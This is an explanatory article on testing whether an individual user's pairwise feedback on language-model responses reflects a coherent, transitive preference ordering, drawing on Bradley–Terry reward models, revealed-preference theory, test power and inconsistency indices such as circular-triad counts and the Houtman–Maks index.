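# Testing whether a user's sparse feedback on AI outputs reflects coherent preferences

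## What pairwise feedback records and what it means for it to be coherent

A large language model can answer the same question in many ways, and people differ over which answer they like. To learn what someone prefers, developers often show them two responses to one prompt and ask them to choose. This choice, called a pairwise comparison, is recorded as the prompt, the two responses, and which one the person picked. The record doesn't include how strongly the person felt or whether they would make the same choice a day later.

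Developers pool these records from many people to train one model for everyone. Increasingly, they also use them for personalization, which means adapting a model's outputs to one user based on that user's own feedback. That feedback may consist of only a few dozen choices. Ranking responses on a user's behalf assumes that the user has a ranking. In the twentieth century, economists devised a test of that kind of assumption for shoppers' choices, and it applies to chatbot feedback with little change.

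### From choices to scores

The standard way to train a model on human choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides it into three stages. Developers first train the language model on good example answers. They then use people's comparisons to fit a reward model, which is a function that gives each response to a prompt a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high reward, while keeping the model close to where it started.

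Choices are not numbers, so developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a user's scores for three explanations of compound interest are 2 for a two-sentence summary (A), 1 for a worked example (B) and 0 for a derivation of the formula (C). The user then picks A over B with probability 0.73, B over C with probability 0.73, and A over C with probability 0.88. Equal scores would give 0.5. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out.

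To fit the formula, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If a user picked A over B in eight comparisons out of ten, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 8/2, about 1.39. A single choice yields no finite answer, because a bigger gap in the winner's favor always fits better. When feedback is sparse, something besides the user's own choices has to constrain the scores.

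### Doing the same for one user

*PerSPL* (2026) observes that most reward models learn one notion of a good response for the whole population. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal response to a casual one and another user prefers the reverse. A shared reward model averages the two signals, scores the responses about equally, and satisfies neither user.

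A personalized reward model has far less data to learn from. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allows 50 comparisons per new user in one of its tests. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) simulates students who each ask a tutor 24 questions in one session and, for each question, choose between answers in two of six teaching styles. Its algorithm uses feedback from earlier sessions to fit a population model, which describes how preferences vary across students, and starts each new student from that model. On students and topics held back from development, it removed 44 to 48% of the avoidable loss in answer quality that comes from showing random pairs. However, a language model played the students from written profiles that stayed the same throughout a session, so the benchmark has stable preferences built in.

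The same caution applies to *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which infers how much weight a user gives to each of several qualities of a response. In simulation, its 90% intervals contained the true weights about 89% of the time after 10 or 25 choices. The simulated users chose exactly according to the model, so the result shows that the calculation works for users with fixed weights, but not whether a given person has them.

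Some methods assume that choices contain no random error at all. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) treats each choice as the sign of the difference between two hidden rewards, so the response with the higher reward always wins. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) assumes choices are "consistent and noise-free" so that it can ask fewer questions. Its algorithm discards every candidate description of the user's taste that disagrees with an answer. If this eliminates every candidate, the algorithm keeps the single best-fitting estimate. No other response can then score above the current favorite, so the algorithm stops asking and returns that favorite, just as it would for a user whose answers were consistent.

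### The picture of the user underneath

These methods assume that each person has a single ordering of the possible responses and that each choice reflects that ordering, usually with some random error. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from this assumption. It starts with preferences that are complete, meaning that the person can rank any two responses, and transitive, meaning that preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. Scores can represent such preferences. Because people choose differently on different occasions, the model adds a random disturbance to each score each time the person chooses. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability.

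The user's underlying ordering is transitive, but the recorded choices may not be. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a user who compares each pair once will pick A over B, B over C and C over A about 6% of the time, and will make the three opposite choices equally often. About one in eight such users therefore produces a cycle, a chain of choices that returns to its start, despite having a transitive ordering. A cycle among exactly three items is called a circular triad.

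The model cannot represent a user whose choices reliably form a cycle. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each in 80% of repeated comparisons. To match those rates, each score gap would have to be 1.39. But the three gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always sum to zero, so if they are equal they must all be zero, and a gap of zero means even odds. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) gives this proof in general form.

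Fitting still produces scores for such a user. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, given enough data, fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. If each pair comes up equally often, the closest model here gives all three responses the same score. A developer would conclude that the user is indifferent, even though the user's choices are predictable four times in five. *Mind the Gap* (2026) acknowledges that no single-score reward model can fully capture cyclic preferences, and that the methods that handle them give up on reward modeling.

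How much this matters depends on how often people's preferences violate transitivity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity among four assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and notes that they are often violated in practice. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites documented cases of intransitivity in animal dominance hierarchies, competitive games and human judgments. These cases suggest that chatbot users' preferences could also contain cycles, but they don't show how often, which is a reason to test the individual user.

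### Revealed preference and the ban on cycles

Economists faced the same problem with records of consumer choices. Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left that person better off. In *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain that a consumer who chose bundle x when bundle y was also available, perhaps because y cost less, has revealed a preference for x over y.

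Samuelson's weak axiom requires that a consumer who reveals a preference for x over y never reveal a preference for y over x. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended this requirement from pairs to chains. His strong axiom of revealed preference rules out cycles of any length, so a consumer who reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z must never reveal a preference for z over x.

Consumers may be indifferent between some bundles of goods. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) allows for this by ruling out only those cycles in which at least one chosen bundle cost strictly more than the bundle it was chosen over. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function would explain every purchase on it. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) is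 a survey built around this theorem.

Choices are rationalizable if a single ordering of the items would produce all of them. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a person indifferent between everything could have made any choices, so the definition must rule out that trivial explanation. In pairwise feedback without a button for ties, the analyst does this by reading each choice as a strict preference. The test then doesn't need prices. Marcel Richter proved in 1966 that a no-cycle condition is necessary and sufficient for choices to be rationalizable, for options of any kind, including language model responses. The analyst also doesn't have to guess the user's ordering beforehand, because *Choice and Market Design* (2021) proves that choices are rationalizable if and only if the preferences they reveal rationalize them.

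Pairwise choices without ties can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each response and, for every choice, an arrow from the response the user picked to the one the user rejected. The choices are rationalizable, meaning that some ranking agrees with all of them, exactly when no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. If a path does lead back, a ranking that agreed with every arrow would have to place some response above itself. If no path does, at least one response has no arrow pointing at it. Ranking that response first, removing it and its arrows, and repeating the process for each next position produces a ranking that agrees with every choice.

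Suppose a fourth explanation of compound interest, an analogy called D, is added to the other three, and the user picks A over B, B over C, A over D and D over C. Two orderings fit these choices, since A must come first and C last, but B and D can go in either order. Passing the test therefore need not settle the ranking. Now suppose the user also picks C over A. The arrows form a cycle from A to B to C and back to A, so no ordering fits all five choices. Dropping the last choice would make both earlier orderings fit again. Because one choice can make this difference, analysts usually measure how far a set of choices is from fitting an ordering, as well as whether it fits one. If the user sees the same pair twice and picks a different answer each time, those two choices form a cycle of length two.

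The strong axiom and the Bradley–Terry model are strict in different ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes Bradley–Terry consistency as strictly stronger than GARP, since it adds conditions on probabilities and a specific form for the hidden reward. The strength of each preference has to fit as well as its direction. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. Someone who chose A over C only 75% of the time would have a clear ordering but still not fit the model. But when applied to single choices, the strong axiom allows no errors, so the one user in eight who left a cycle by chance fails it.

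*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) and other papers apply the same kind of axiom to language models' own choices rather than to users' feedback.

### What can make a user's choices look incoherent

A user may pick A over B, B over C and C over A even if their preferences are orderly at every moment. This cycle can result from random error, switching between several orderings, effects of context or presentation, or changes in preferences over time.

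Random error covers misreadings, misclicks and near-ties, and it grows as the responses get closer in the user's view. The chance of a circular triad was about 13% with scores of 2, 1 and 0, but it rises to 25% with three equal scores because every comparison is equally likely to go either way.

A user may rank the same responses to a prompt differently depending on their purpose. For example, a user in a hurry ranks the summary first, the worked example second and the derivation last, but the same user puts the derivation first when studying for an exam. If nobody records the purpose, two choices made in a hurry (summary over worked example, worked example over derivation) and one made while studying (derivation over summary) are enough to form a cycle. Preferences that vary across prompts don't create this problem. Puech and colleagues describe a student who wants a proof for a definition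 and numbered steps for a computation. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the responses to the two questions are different items.

Context and presentation can change a user's choice without changing their preference ordering. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, fatigue and interface design among the factors that affect human judgments, and warns that longer answers look more helpful and that people can prefer fluent answers that are wrong. The order of the two responses can matter too. Puech and colleagues guarded against this with their simulated students by presenting every pair in both orders and under both assignments of the labels A and B, and by sampling sixteen choices per comparison. A human user would find it hard to tolerate answering the same question sixteen times.

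Preferences also change. The user may have picked A over B and B over C as a beginner, and C over A a month later, after learning the algebra. The choices from each period fit an ordering, and the cycle appears only when someone pools them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the same problem "drift" when it occurs among paid annotators.

The alternative to all four explanations is that the record is accurate and the user's preference is cyclic, meaning the user really does favor A over B, B over C and C over A. Raheja and Pochhi explain such cycles by different attributes dominating different comparisons. The user might prefer the summary to the worked example because it is shorter, the worked example to the derivation because it is easier, and the derivation to the summary because it is more complete.

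A person's choices may also not reflect any existing preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points to generic greetings and routine factual answers, which give people nothing to care about but still have to be rated. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. A person may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. The same paper grants that many judgments probably do rest on stable preferences, especially those between responses of clearly different quality. The presence or absence of a cycle is only weak evidence of whether a stable preference exists. Three comparisons among three responses can come out in eight ways, and six of these are rationalizable, so a person who picks at random will make rationalizable choices three times in four.

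## Collecting feedback that is able to fail the test

### Why ordinary logs always pass

A cycle can only appear among choices that share items, and ordinary chatbot feedback contains few of those. Each comparison typically comes with a new question and two new responses. After 40 such comparisons, the graph of the user's choices has 80 dots and 40 arrows, and no two arrows share a dot. The graph therefore can't contain a cycle, and all of the roughly one trillion ways to answer the comparisons are rationalizable. Finding no cycles in such a log is not evidence that the user's preferences are coherent.

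Consumer experiments can go wrong in the same way. Subjects typically pick one bundle of goods from each of several budgets. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, point out that if the budgets never cross, no set of choices can violate GARP. Of any two budgets, one then lies inside the other. A bundle picked from the edge of the larger budget is unaffordable under the smaller one, so the choice from the smaller budget can't reveal the opposite preference.

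Comparisons need to share items, but that isn't enough. If a user compares A with B, B with C, and C with D, no set of answers can form a cycle. Some systems deliberately produce records like this to save time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) describes software that skips any pair whose result follows from earlier answers, so a user who picks A over B and B over C never sees A against C. A good sorting procedure can rank six responses this way in at most 10 comparisons, instead of the 15 needed to compare every pair. But the procedure assumes transitivity, so its record cannot contain a cycle. Amidei suggests checking a sample of each annotator's choices for consistency before relying on the shortcut.

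PrefGraph's *Identification and Failure Modes*, a guide to testing purchase and click records, warns that when an algorithm uses a person's past choices to pick the options they see, a consistency score partly measures the algorithm. For example, a chatbot that has learned to show a user mostly bulleted lists gives that user few chances to make a choice that contradicts a taste for lists. The analyst should therefore fix the set of items before the user makes the first choice.

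### Responses, models or attributes

The analyst also has to choose which items the user will compare. The most direct option is to have the user compare several responses to one prompt in pairs. Since every choice concerns the same prompt, a change of topic cannot explain a cycle. However, the result covers only that prompt, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 6 for four responses to 15 for six and 28 for eight.

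The responses must also differ enough for the user to care which one they get. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had each of 25 language models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, while randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Six responses from one model may therefore be six versions of the same answer, and even a user with firm tastes would have little basis for choosing between them.

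However, embeddings miss some differences that people notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of responses. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but raters scored its similarity 2 out of 5 overall and 1 out of 5 for form. The use of lists in both responses correlated at 0.59 with the ratings of form but at only 0.14 with embedding similarity. An analyst can therefore make a set of responses more varied by changing layout and length as well as content.

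Another option is to rank models. If a user prefers model X's answer to model Y's, the analyst draws an arrow from X to Y, and later prompts add arrows among the same models. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read two models' answers, and vote for one or declare a tie. Of the 13,383 users in a public dataset, they kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. These users had each entered an average of 59 different prompts. They ranked the models for each user with both the Bradley–Terry model and Elo ratings, a chess system that moves points from loser to winner after each match, and compared each user's rankings with those based on everyone's votes.

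The Elo rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the global ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The Bradley–Terry rankings averaged 0.04, and 57% of users scored below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that global rankings are a poor guide to most individuals' preferences. But both sets of rankings come from the same votes, so unusual tastes alone cannot explain why the Elo rankings partly follow the global ranking while the Bradley–Terry rankings barely do. Sparse data probably contributes. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so 59 votes leave most pairs uncompared, and a model that won all of its few matches has no finite best-fitting Bradley–Terry score.

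The rankings may still contain some real information about individuals. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' Elo scores from the topics and style of their prompts, with 35% less error than predicting the average for everyone. For Bradley–Terry scores, the reduction was 12%. However, they tested this on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose the prediction model's design, which tends to exaggerate the improvement.

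The study did not test for cycles, although its data would allow it. If a user's 59 votes covered 59 different pairs of models chosen at random, the user would have compared all three pairs in about 33 of the 1,140 possible sets of three models. A user who picked winners at random would produce cycles in about eight of those 33 sets. With only 25 votes, a user would have compared all three pairs in about two sets.

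When a user ranks models, a cycle may come from differences between the prompts. The user might prefer X to Y on a coding question, Y to Z on a recipe and Z to X on a poem, while having a sensible ordering for each kind of task. Restricting the test to one kind of task reduces this problem but leaves fewer votes. Even so, models have habits that a user could consistently like or dislike. Across 18 models, Qiu and colleagues found that responses from the same model began and ended much more similarly than responses from different models.

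The remaining option is to rank attributes, such as brevity, warmth or the use of examples. The same attributes recur from prompt to prompt, so a few choices can connect them, and a personalized system can apply the resulting ranking to the next question. If a user picks a brief response over one full of examples, the analyst records that brevity beat examples. This assumes that the user chose based on those attributes, but the user may have rejected the response with examples because it contained a mistake.

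People usually weigh several qualities at once. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored about 5,000 pairs of long answers on nine qualities and tested which ones predicted people's choices. Coherence and completeness mattered most, while conciseness, factual accuracy and the use of examples had a moderate influence. Crediting each choice to a single quality will therefore often be wrong. Amidei warns that this can also create false cycles when a person switches criteria between comparisons.

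An analyst can reduce this risk by editing one response into several versions, one briefer, one warmer and one with more examples, while keeping the facts the same. Alternatively, the analyst can ask users to judge each quality separately. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared pairs of responses on seven dimensions, including clarity and tone, and gave an overall preference. But eight judgments per pair is a lot to ask of an ordinary user, and asking about tone may lead people to give it more weight.

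### How hard the test is to pass by chance

A test may be too easy to pass even when cycles are possible. One check is to calculate how often someone would pass by flipping a coin for every pair. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced this benchmark for consumer choices. The analyst simulates many consumers who choose at random from each budget, and the test's power is the share who violate the axiom. Andreoni and colleagues applied the benchmark to two experiments. In the first, about sharing money, 75% of simulated random choosers violated GARP, compared with 9% of real subjects. In the second, about gambles, 91% of simulated random choosers and 44% of real subjects violated it.

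For pairwise comparisons, the analyst can calculate the benchmark exactly. Suppose a user compares every pair among n items once, without ties. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs and each can go two ways, which makes 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of choices. A coin flipper is equally likely to produce any of them. Each ordering of the items matches exactly one pattern, and any two orderings disagree about at least one pair, so n! of the patterns contain no cycle. The coin flipper's chance of passing is therefore

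n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2)

Someone who answers by flipping a coin has a 75% chance of passing with three items, 37.5% with four, 11.7% with five and 2.2% with six. By the usual 5% standard, fewer than one coin flipper in 20 should pass, so a single set needs at least six items and 15 comparisons.

Most users probably don't answer every comparison at random. *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests* (Hjertstrand, 2021) measures power against consumers who spend only part of their money at random. The equivalent here is a user who has an ordering but guesses on some comparisons. The table gives the chance that such a user passes, assuming independent guesses.

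| Items | Comparisons | Guesses every time | Guesses half the time | Guesses one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 81% | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% | 51% | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% | 24% | 55% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.2% | 8.5% | 37% |

If a user's comparisons of six items contain no cycles, we can reject pure guessing at the 5% level, but we can't rule out that the user guessed half the time. Fairly consistent users also often fail this test. Someone who guesses on only one comparison in five will produce at least one cycle nearly two times in three, so a single cycle is not good evidence that the user has no ordering.

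The arrangement of the comparisons matters as much as their number. A coin flipper always passes 15 comparisons on 15 separate prompts. If the 15 comparisons join 15 items in a ring, the coin flipper still passes 99.99% of the time, because a cycle requires every preference to point the same way around the ring. Splitting the 15 comparisons into five separate sets of three items lowers the chance to 24%, and using them all on one set of six lowers it to 2.2%. Smaller sets can also meet the 5% standard, but they need more comparisons. If a cycle in any set counts as a failure, the test needs two sets of five items (20 comparisons), four sets of four (24) or eleven sets of three (33).

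When a user has compared only some of the pairs, the formula no longer applies, so the analyst has to simulate random choices by keeping the pairs the user saw and replacing each choice with a coin flip. Repeating this many times shows how often no cycle appears by chance. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of benchmark for language models' own choices between films. It also simulates choices from a fitted Bradley–Terry model to show how many cycles to expect from a chooser who has an ordering but makes random errors.

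To judge a test on a whole group of users, the analyst can compare the group's pass rate with the coin flippers' pass rate. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, observe that when data pass a revealed preference test, the theory may be right or the test may be so weak that "almost anything goes." To tell these apart, they use a measure that Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, defines as

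m = r − a

Here r is the hit rate, the share of observations that the theory predicts correctly, and a is the area, the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. When users compare every pair of items, the area is the coin flipper's chance of passing. If 90% of users pass a test with three items, predictive success is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. If only 60% pass a test with six items, it is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58, so the lower pass rate is much better evidence of orderly preferences. In a log of unconnected prompts, every user and every coin flipper passes, so predictive success is zero. The experiments on sharing and gambling score 0.66 and 0.47, respectively.

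Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are consumers rational?* that this measure does not show whether a particular person is consistent. They propose assuming that each consumer chooses at random until the data give strong evidence otherwise. The 5% standard applies the same burden of proof to a chatbot user. But a user can pass it without weighing the responses at all, because someone who always picks the longer one will never produce a cycle. PrefGraph gives the similar example of a shopper who scores high by buying the same basket every week out of habit.

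### A minimal design

The smallest single-set test that meets the 5% standard uses one prompt, six clearly different responses and all 15 pairs. The user should still need an answer to the prompt, since otherwise they have little reason to compare the responses. The analyst should choose the responses in advance and not skip pairs whose results seem obvious.

The software should randomize which response in each pair appears on the left, because otherwise a careless user could pass. If six responses are labeled A to F and the earlier letter is always on the left, someone who always clicks left will produce the perfectly consistent ordering A, B, C, D, E, F. With random positions, that user's choices will be random, and the user will usually fail.

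The user also needs a way to say that two responses are about equally good. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators who had this option used it in 39 of 96 comparisons, where they would otherwise have had to choose one response. A single tie button is probably enough. *Command A* (2025), a report on the language model of that name, describes a five-point scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. The finer scale made annotators more confident in their ratings but did not change how the models ranked.

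If users can answer "tie", the chance of passing at random depends on how the analyst counts ties. Amidei treats a tie as a claim that two items are exactly equal. A user who picks at random among "first", "second" and "tie" is then transitive on three items in 13 cases out of 27, or 48%. Extending the calculation gives 10% for four items and 0.9% for five, so five items would be enough. But this rule also fails a user who ties A with B and B with C and then prefers A to C, which could easily happen if the user notices only larger differences. It is safer to leave ties out of the graph and count only cycles made entirely of strict preferences. Each tie then makes the test easier to pass by chance, so the analyst should keep the user's ties in place, simulate coin flips for the other pairs, and add a seventh response if the simulated users pass more than 5% of the time.

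A few pairs should appear twice, because only repeats can separate random error from a stable cycle. Swapping the positions the second time also shows whether the user favors one side. The repeats should come well after the first showing, so the user is less likely to remember the earlier answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) waited three days and hid the earlier choices.

Fifteen comparisons and three repeats would be tedious in one sitting, but they can be split into six rounds of three. The first five rounds cover every pair of the six responses, with each response appearing once per round, and the sixth repeats the first.

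| Session | Pairs to show |
|---|---|
| 1 | A–F, B–E, C–D |
| 2 | A–E, D–F, B–C |
| 3 | A–D, C–E, B–F |
| 4 | A–C, B–D, E–F |
| 5 | A–B, C–F, D–E |
| 6 | A–F, B–E, C–D again, with positions swapped |

This fits into normal use. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting preferences from people as they use a model day to day, in a mode that shows two responses side by side. That mode would work for the test if the software also brought back an old prompt sometimes. The record should include the date of each choice, because a user's preferences may change between the first session and the last. To return to the same prompt less often, a developer could use two prompts with five responses each, which takes 20 comparisons plus repeats and covers two questions instead of one.

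### What public datasets allow

The Chatbot Arena data that Gârbacea and colleagues used is enough to test whether its most active users rank models coherently, but not whether any user ranks responses coherently, because nearly every vote concerns a new prompt.

Jiang and colleagues' dataset, Infinity-Chat, could be used to test choices between responses. It has 31,250 human ratings and choices, with 25 people judging each example. Qiu and colleagues report that the pairwise part contains ten pairs of responses for each of 50 prompts. These could be all the possible pairs of five responses, or they could be ten unrelated pairs drawn from 20 responses. Before using the data, an analyst should check that the pairs within a prompt share responses and that the same person judged all those pairs.

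*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for testing personalization methods, with eight responses from different models to each of 10,402 prompts. Its users are simulated. Each one scores a response with a weighted average of ten reward models, and preferences that come from a single score per response can never form a cycle. An analyst could use the responses but would have to collect new choices from real people. PRISM, another public dataset, records people's judgments of four responses at once. Splitting the choice of a favorite into pairs produces three comparisons with the same winner, which also cannot form a cycle.

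No published study appears to have run the full test on individual users' choices between responses. Jahan and colleagues come close, with 1.3 million human judgments and a check for transitivity, but they apply the check to language models acting as judges. Many of their human judgments come from vote totals on Reddit and Stack Exchange, which reflect a crowd's preferences rather than any one person's.

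## Measuring how far one user's choices are from any ordering

A user fails the test whether their choices contain one cycle or many. Random error makes even fairly consistent people fail often, so the analyst needs to know how far the choices are from an ordering. The analyst can count the cycles, or count the fewest choices that would have to change for an ordering to fit them all. The two counts can differ even for a user who made a single odd choice.

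### Counting circular triads

The analyst first draws the graph, with arrows from picked to rejected responses, then repeatedly removes any response that no arrow points to, along with its arrows. If this removes every response, there are no cycles. Otherwise, each remaining response has an arrow pointing to it from another remaining response, so tracing arrows backward must eventually lead to a response already visited. The path between the two visits is a cycle.

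If the user has compared every pair once, counting wins is faster. Five responses in a perfect ordering win 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. If any two responses have the same number of wins, the choices contain a cycle.

When a user has compared every pair of outputs, the analyst only needs to count circular triads, because the outputs in any longer cycle include at least one. Suppose a user picks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. The user must also have compared A with C. If they picked C, then A, B and C form a circular triad, and if they picked A, then A, C and D form one.

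The number of circular triads, d, depends only on the wins. In any three responses that don't form a cycle, exactly one beats both of the others. A response with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 sets of three. Subtracting these from the total number of sets of three leaves the circular ones:

d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned this count into an index in 1940. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* (2018) credits them with what was probably the first concept of inconsistency for pairwise comparisons. Their coefficient of consistence divides d by the largest number of circular triads that n items allow, and subtracts the result from 1:

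1 − 24d / (n³ − n) if n is odd

1 − 24d / (n³ − 4n) if n is even

A coefficient of 1 means no circular triads, and 0 means as many as possible. Values in between are hard to compare when the number of responses, n, differs. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) rewrite the coefficient in *Can LLMs Rank?* as 1 − rk, where r is the share of all sets of three responses that are circular, and k is 4(n − 2)/(n + 1) for odd n and 4(n − 1)/(n + 2) for even n. If one set of three in ten is circular, the coefficient is 0.80 with five responses and 0.72 with eight, and it approaches 0.60 as n grows. Someone who flips a coin for every pair makes a quarter of the sets of three circular on average, so they average a coefficient of 0.75 with three responses, 0.5 with five and 0.375 with six.

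Amidei avoids this problem by correcting for chance. The corrected score is (t − c)/(1 − c), where t is the share of sets of three that are transitive and c is the share expected from random answers. Annotators who answer at random then score zero on average, whatever the number of responses. But Amidei considers the measure unsuitable when annotators can't declare ties, because c is then as high as 0.75.

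When ties or skipped pairs leave gaps in the graph, Pokharel and colleagues estimate r from the sets of three responses in which the user chose a winner in all three pairs. Suppose a user compares every pair among six responses and declares two ties that have no response in common. Of the 20 sets of three, 12 are still complete. If one of these is circular, the estimated coefficient is 1 − 2.5/12, or 0.79.

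The estimate is unbiased when the gaps are unrelated to the user's answers. Gaps left by ties are related to them, because ties occur where responses are close. Random errors also tend to create cycles there, so the estimate will probably make the user look too consistent. With gaps, a cycle of four can exist without any circular triad, so the analyst should still search for longer cycles. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the index to graphs that include ties, but more kinds of triad then count as inconsistent.

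### Finding the nearest ordering

The nearest ordering is the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the user's recorded choices. The number of choices it contradicts is another measure of inconsistency. According to Mass et al. (1995), this number is known as Slater's i, after a procedure published in 1961. They also note that several orderings can tie for nearest.

Economists use a similar measure for purchases. In 1985, Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed looking for the largest part of a person's choices that a single ordering would explain. The Houtman–Maks index can be written as the share of choices left over, so that 0 means perfect consistency. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, proposed the swaps index, which also reflects how bad each contradicted choice was:

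I = min over P of Σ f(M, a) × |{x in M : x P a}|

Here P is a candidate ordering, M is a menu of options, a is the option the user picked from it, and f(M, a) is the share of the user's choices in which they picked a from M. The last term is the number of options on the menu that P ranks above a. *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice* (Lu and Netzer, 2023) describes these as the options that the person must have "overlooked." The index is the smallest total across all orderings.

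For pairwise comparisons, the two indices are identical. The user rejects only one option in each comparison, so the last term is 0 if P ranks the chosen option higher and 1 if it doesn't. The sum is therefore the share of choices that P contradicts.

The indices differ when an interface shows more than two responses at once. If a user picks the worst of four responses, the swaps index counts three swaps, but the Houtman–Maks index counts one contradicted choice. Apesteguia and Ballester compared the indices on an experiment in which 128 people aged 7 to 21 chose between bundles of two goods from 11 menus. One participant scored 2/11 on the Houtman–Maks index but 5/11 on the swaps index, because the mistakes were large. Another made three mild mistakes and scored 3/11 on both. Such disagreements between the indices were uncommon, and their rank correlation was 0.97 among the 58 participants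 whose choices fitted no ordering.

In graph theory, a feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. When the user has compared every pair once, reversing the arrows in the smallest such set produces a nearest ordering. Song, Yang and Zang (2026) note in *Tournament Ranking* that finding this smallest set is NP-hard even when every pair has been compared. No known method is therefore guaranteed to solve large cases exactly in a reasonable time, but good approximations exist.

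The difficulty hardly matters when testing one user. Five responses can be ordered in 120 ways, six in 720 and eight in 40,320, and a computer can check all of these orderings almost instantly. Twenty models have more than two quintillion possible orderings, but a computer can find the nearest one by working through about a million subsets of the models instead. For each subset, it finds the ordering that contradicts the fewest of the user's choices, reusing its stored results for smaller subsets. The ordering it finds for the full set is the nearest one.

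With five responses, the analyst can also check the answer by hand. Two cycles with no comparison in common take at least two reversals to fix, so the number of reversals must be at least the number of such separate cycles. Song and colleagues cite proofs that, with five items, the largest possible number of separate cycles equals the fewest reversals needed.

### Two users with one odd choice each

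Suppose two users each compare all ten pairs of five responses, A to E. Both follow the ordering A, B, C, D, E except for one choice. User 1 picks E over A, and User 2 picks C over A.

| | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd choice | E over A | C over A |
| Wins for A, B, C, D, E | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 |
| Circular triads | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| Coefficient of consistence | 1 − 72/120 = 0.4 | 1 − 24/120 = 0.8 |
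| Houtman–Maks and swaps indices | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Nearest orderings | ABCDE | ABCDE, BCADE, CABDE |

User 2 has a much higher coefficient of consistence, but the analyst knows more about User 1's ranking. User 1's three circular triads are ABE, ACE and ADE. They share only the choice of E over A, so reversing it is the only single change that removes all three. User 1 therefore has only one nearest ordering, which puts A first.

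User 2's only circular triad is A over B, B over C and C over A. Reversing any one of these choices removes it, and each reversal produces a different ordering. All three orderings put D fourth and E last, but the best response could be A, B or C. A system designed to show User 2 their favorite response would have no basis for choosing among those three.

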